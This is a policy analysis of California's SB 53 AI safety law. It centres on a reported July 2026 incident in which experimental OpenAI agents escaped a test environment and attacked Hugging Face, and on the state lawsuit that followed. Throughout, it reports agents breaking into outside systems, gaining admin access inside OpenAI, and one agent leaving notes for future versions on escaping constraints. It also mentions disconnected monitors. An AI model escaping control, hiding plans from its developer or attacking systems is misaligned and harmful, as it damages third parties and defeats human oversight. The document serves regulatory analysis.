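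In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a research environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The fullest official account is the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit. It describes hundreds of agents working together for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

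The complaint also lists later discoveries that OpenAI's agents had entered informational websites, databases of widely used code, and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Another was that a swarm of agents had gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though that number doesn't show how serious each episode was.

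Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

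### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California officials said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, defines a critical safety incident in four clauses. Assuming that OpenAI had trained the models with enough computing power to count as frontier models, the clauses apply as follows:

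| What the clause covers | Does the attack on Hugging Face fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or taking them, that results in death or bodily injury | No, since nobody is known to have been hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | The conduct fits, but the harm was apparently far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
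| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The attack falls outside the clause on catastrophic risk only because of its scale. It seems to have been both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. Damaged or stolen data could count as property losses, since "property" includes intangible property, but the losses would have to exceed $1 billion.

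The deception clause is the closest fit. Escaping from a test environment isn't necessarily deceptive, since a model might find an open route to the internet. But in a letter to OpenAI, a coalition of state attorneys general (2026) quotes a report that one agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. Hiding those notes from OpenAI would look more like deception. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack other systems, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI.

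The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It could point to hundreds of agents attacking a real company together. OpenAI could answer that the attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Because the developer first decides whether to report, doubtful cases will often go unreported.

Under the definition, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control of a model that caused one person a minor injury, but entering a foreign government's health records doesn't seem to require a report if nobody is hurt. A legislative analysis for the California State Assembly described the purpose of reporting as making sure that "severe or high-risk events are tracked", but the clauses are considerably narrower.

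Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. That bill would probably have covered the attack. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The definition required neither injury nor deception, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had increased.

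The law's defenders don't claim that the present definition is adequate. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and treats the unauthorised access to outside databases as evidence that once-hypothetical risks have become real. It also lists how incident information is sorted among the choices that will shape how California manages risk. Sorting is a practical problem because a duty to report every loss of control would have produced more than 80 reports from OpenAI alone. That volume is a reason to rank reports by seriousness, but not to leave out an attack on another company. Supporters value SB 53 mainly as a way for officials to learn about AI risks, yet its incident rules missed what was probably the most informative event of its first year.

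OpenAI also wanted SB 53 changed, saying in August that it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). AB 1 would extend the definition to incidents like these.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

The first coordinated response from law enforcement came from states other than California. On 4 August, 15 attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and other laws. In the letter, which couldn't compel OpenAI to act, they told the company to preserve its records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also wanted it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show the testing was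 safe, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, as the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced. About seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued. The title page of the complaint cites two laws:

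- The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and constant oversight.
- The law on public nuisance lets the state act against something that endangers a community. The state alleges that OpenAI's testing puts anyone with a computer connected to the internet at risk.

The title page of the state's complaint doesn't list SB 53. The state could still rely on it, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53's central duty. But SB 53 makes only the published framework binding, and a company's internal policies may go well beyond it.

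Under the older laws, Bonta doesn't have to show that the attack was a critical safety incident, and he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 relies mainly on penalties. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are much lower than under SB 53, at most $2,500 per violation, but courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a company misled. The nuisance claim is less certain, since judges have rarely applied nuisance law to software testing.

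OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state was targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers have found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. The break-ins at other developers somewhat weaken Bonta's claim that OpenAI's internal culture caused the attack, but they do less to weaken the claim that its tests endangered other people. The court has not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

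Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and refusing to describe all the incidents it knows about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The company allegedly answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. He issued the subpoenas under his general powers as attorney general because SB 53 gives him no right to inspect a developer. If the allegation is true, even a large state conducting a formal investigation couldn't quickly find out what had happened inside the company.

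Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that Bonta's office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires could help the state know what to ask for, but they wouldn't give the office access to a developer's systems.

### How many reports California has received

People outside the government cannot tell how many reports have been filed under SB 53. Developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through an online portal, but the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which describes the portal, gives no count. Incident reports, developers' summaries of risks from internal use and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law.

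From January 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). But if Cal OES counts only events that meet the statutory definition, it could report no incidents for a year in which one company lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

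OpenAI may have told the state more in its confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but a developer that didn't think its test environment posed a catastrophic risk might have had little to include.

### Which employees the law protects

Employees are most likely to see a breach that doesn't cause visible harm, but SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) says that late amendments narrowed this group.

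The summer's incidents show who might fall outside SB 53's whistleblower protections. The letter from the attorneys general cites reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of data. A safety researcher who noticed a disconnected monitor would probably qualify for protection. An engineer who maintained the training computers might notice it first, but might not qualify if they had no formal responsibility for catastrophic risk. SB 53 wouldn't normally protect a contractor or outside evaluator, because neither is an employee of the developer.

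California's general whistleblower law fills part of this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government or a superior. Since SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, the engineer could report a broken commitment with legal protection. The protection is much less certain if the framework never promised to keep the monitor on, because the engineer would then be reporting a danger rather than an illegal act, and SB 53 protects only the narrower group when they report dangers.

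Vague promises are a problem for employees as well as regulators, because an employee who complains must guess whether a judge would later agree that the company broke the law.

European law protects whistleblowers more broadly. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. The directive may not protect staff in California, where many frontier developers do most of their work.

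### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act has no enforcement record because it doesn't take effect until January 2027. The state attorney general will bring cases, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The office could become more important than the act's higher penalties, since California has no agency dedicated to supervising frontier developers. Illinois's SB 315 is at an even earlier stage, with no publicly known enforcement.

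The European Commission already has stronger powers than any of these states. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market.

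The European Commission can fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading answers as well as for breaking the main rules. If OpenAI had answered a formal request from the Commission in the way Bonta describes, the Commission could have fined the company for that answer without first proving that the tests were unsafe.

The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or ordered a model off the market in its first four months of enforcement. Four months is too short a time to judge its record, particularly as developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

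Europe's rules might also have covered more of July's attack on Hugging Face. The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks involving a model, even if no one was injured. However, the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies have placed on the European market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so OpenAI could argue that the reporting duty didn't yet apply.

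### What time could fix and what it could not

Courts and agencies will reduce some of the uncertainty about SB 53 as they apply it. No judge has yet decided how precisely a developer must follow its framework, or how to count the violations in one episode. The absence of a penalty in the first year is only weak evidence that the law doesn't work, because regulators often need more than a year to investigate a large company. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, took almost four years after a recall to settle with the treadmill maker Johnson.

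Other problems come from the text, so waiting won't solve them:

| Issue | Too early to judge, or a gap in the law? |
|---|---|
| No announced penalty under SB 53 | Too early |
| No published count of incidents | Too early, but the first count will use the narrow definition |
| Loss of control without injury | Gap, unless the deception clause applies |
| No power to inspect a developer | Gap |
| Contractors and outside evaluators who report a danger | Gap |
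| No known European fine | Too early |

The Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers SB 53 covers, but it is not required to review what counts as a critical safety incident. Unless the legislature changes that definition, a developer whose AI agents break into another company may again have no clear duty to report it to the state.
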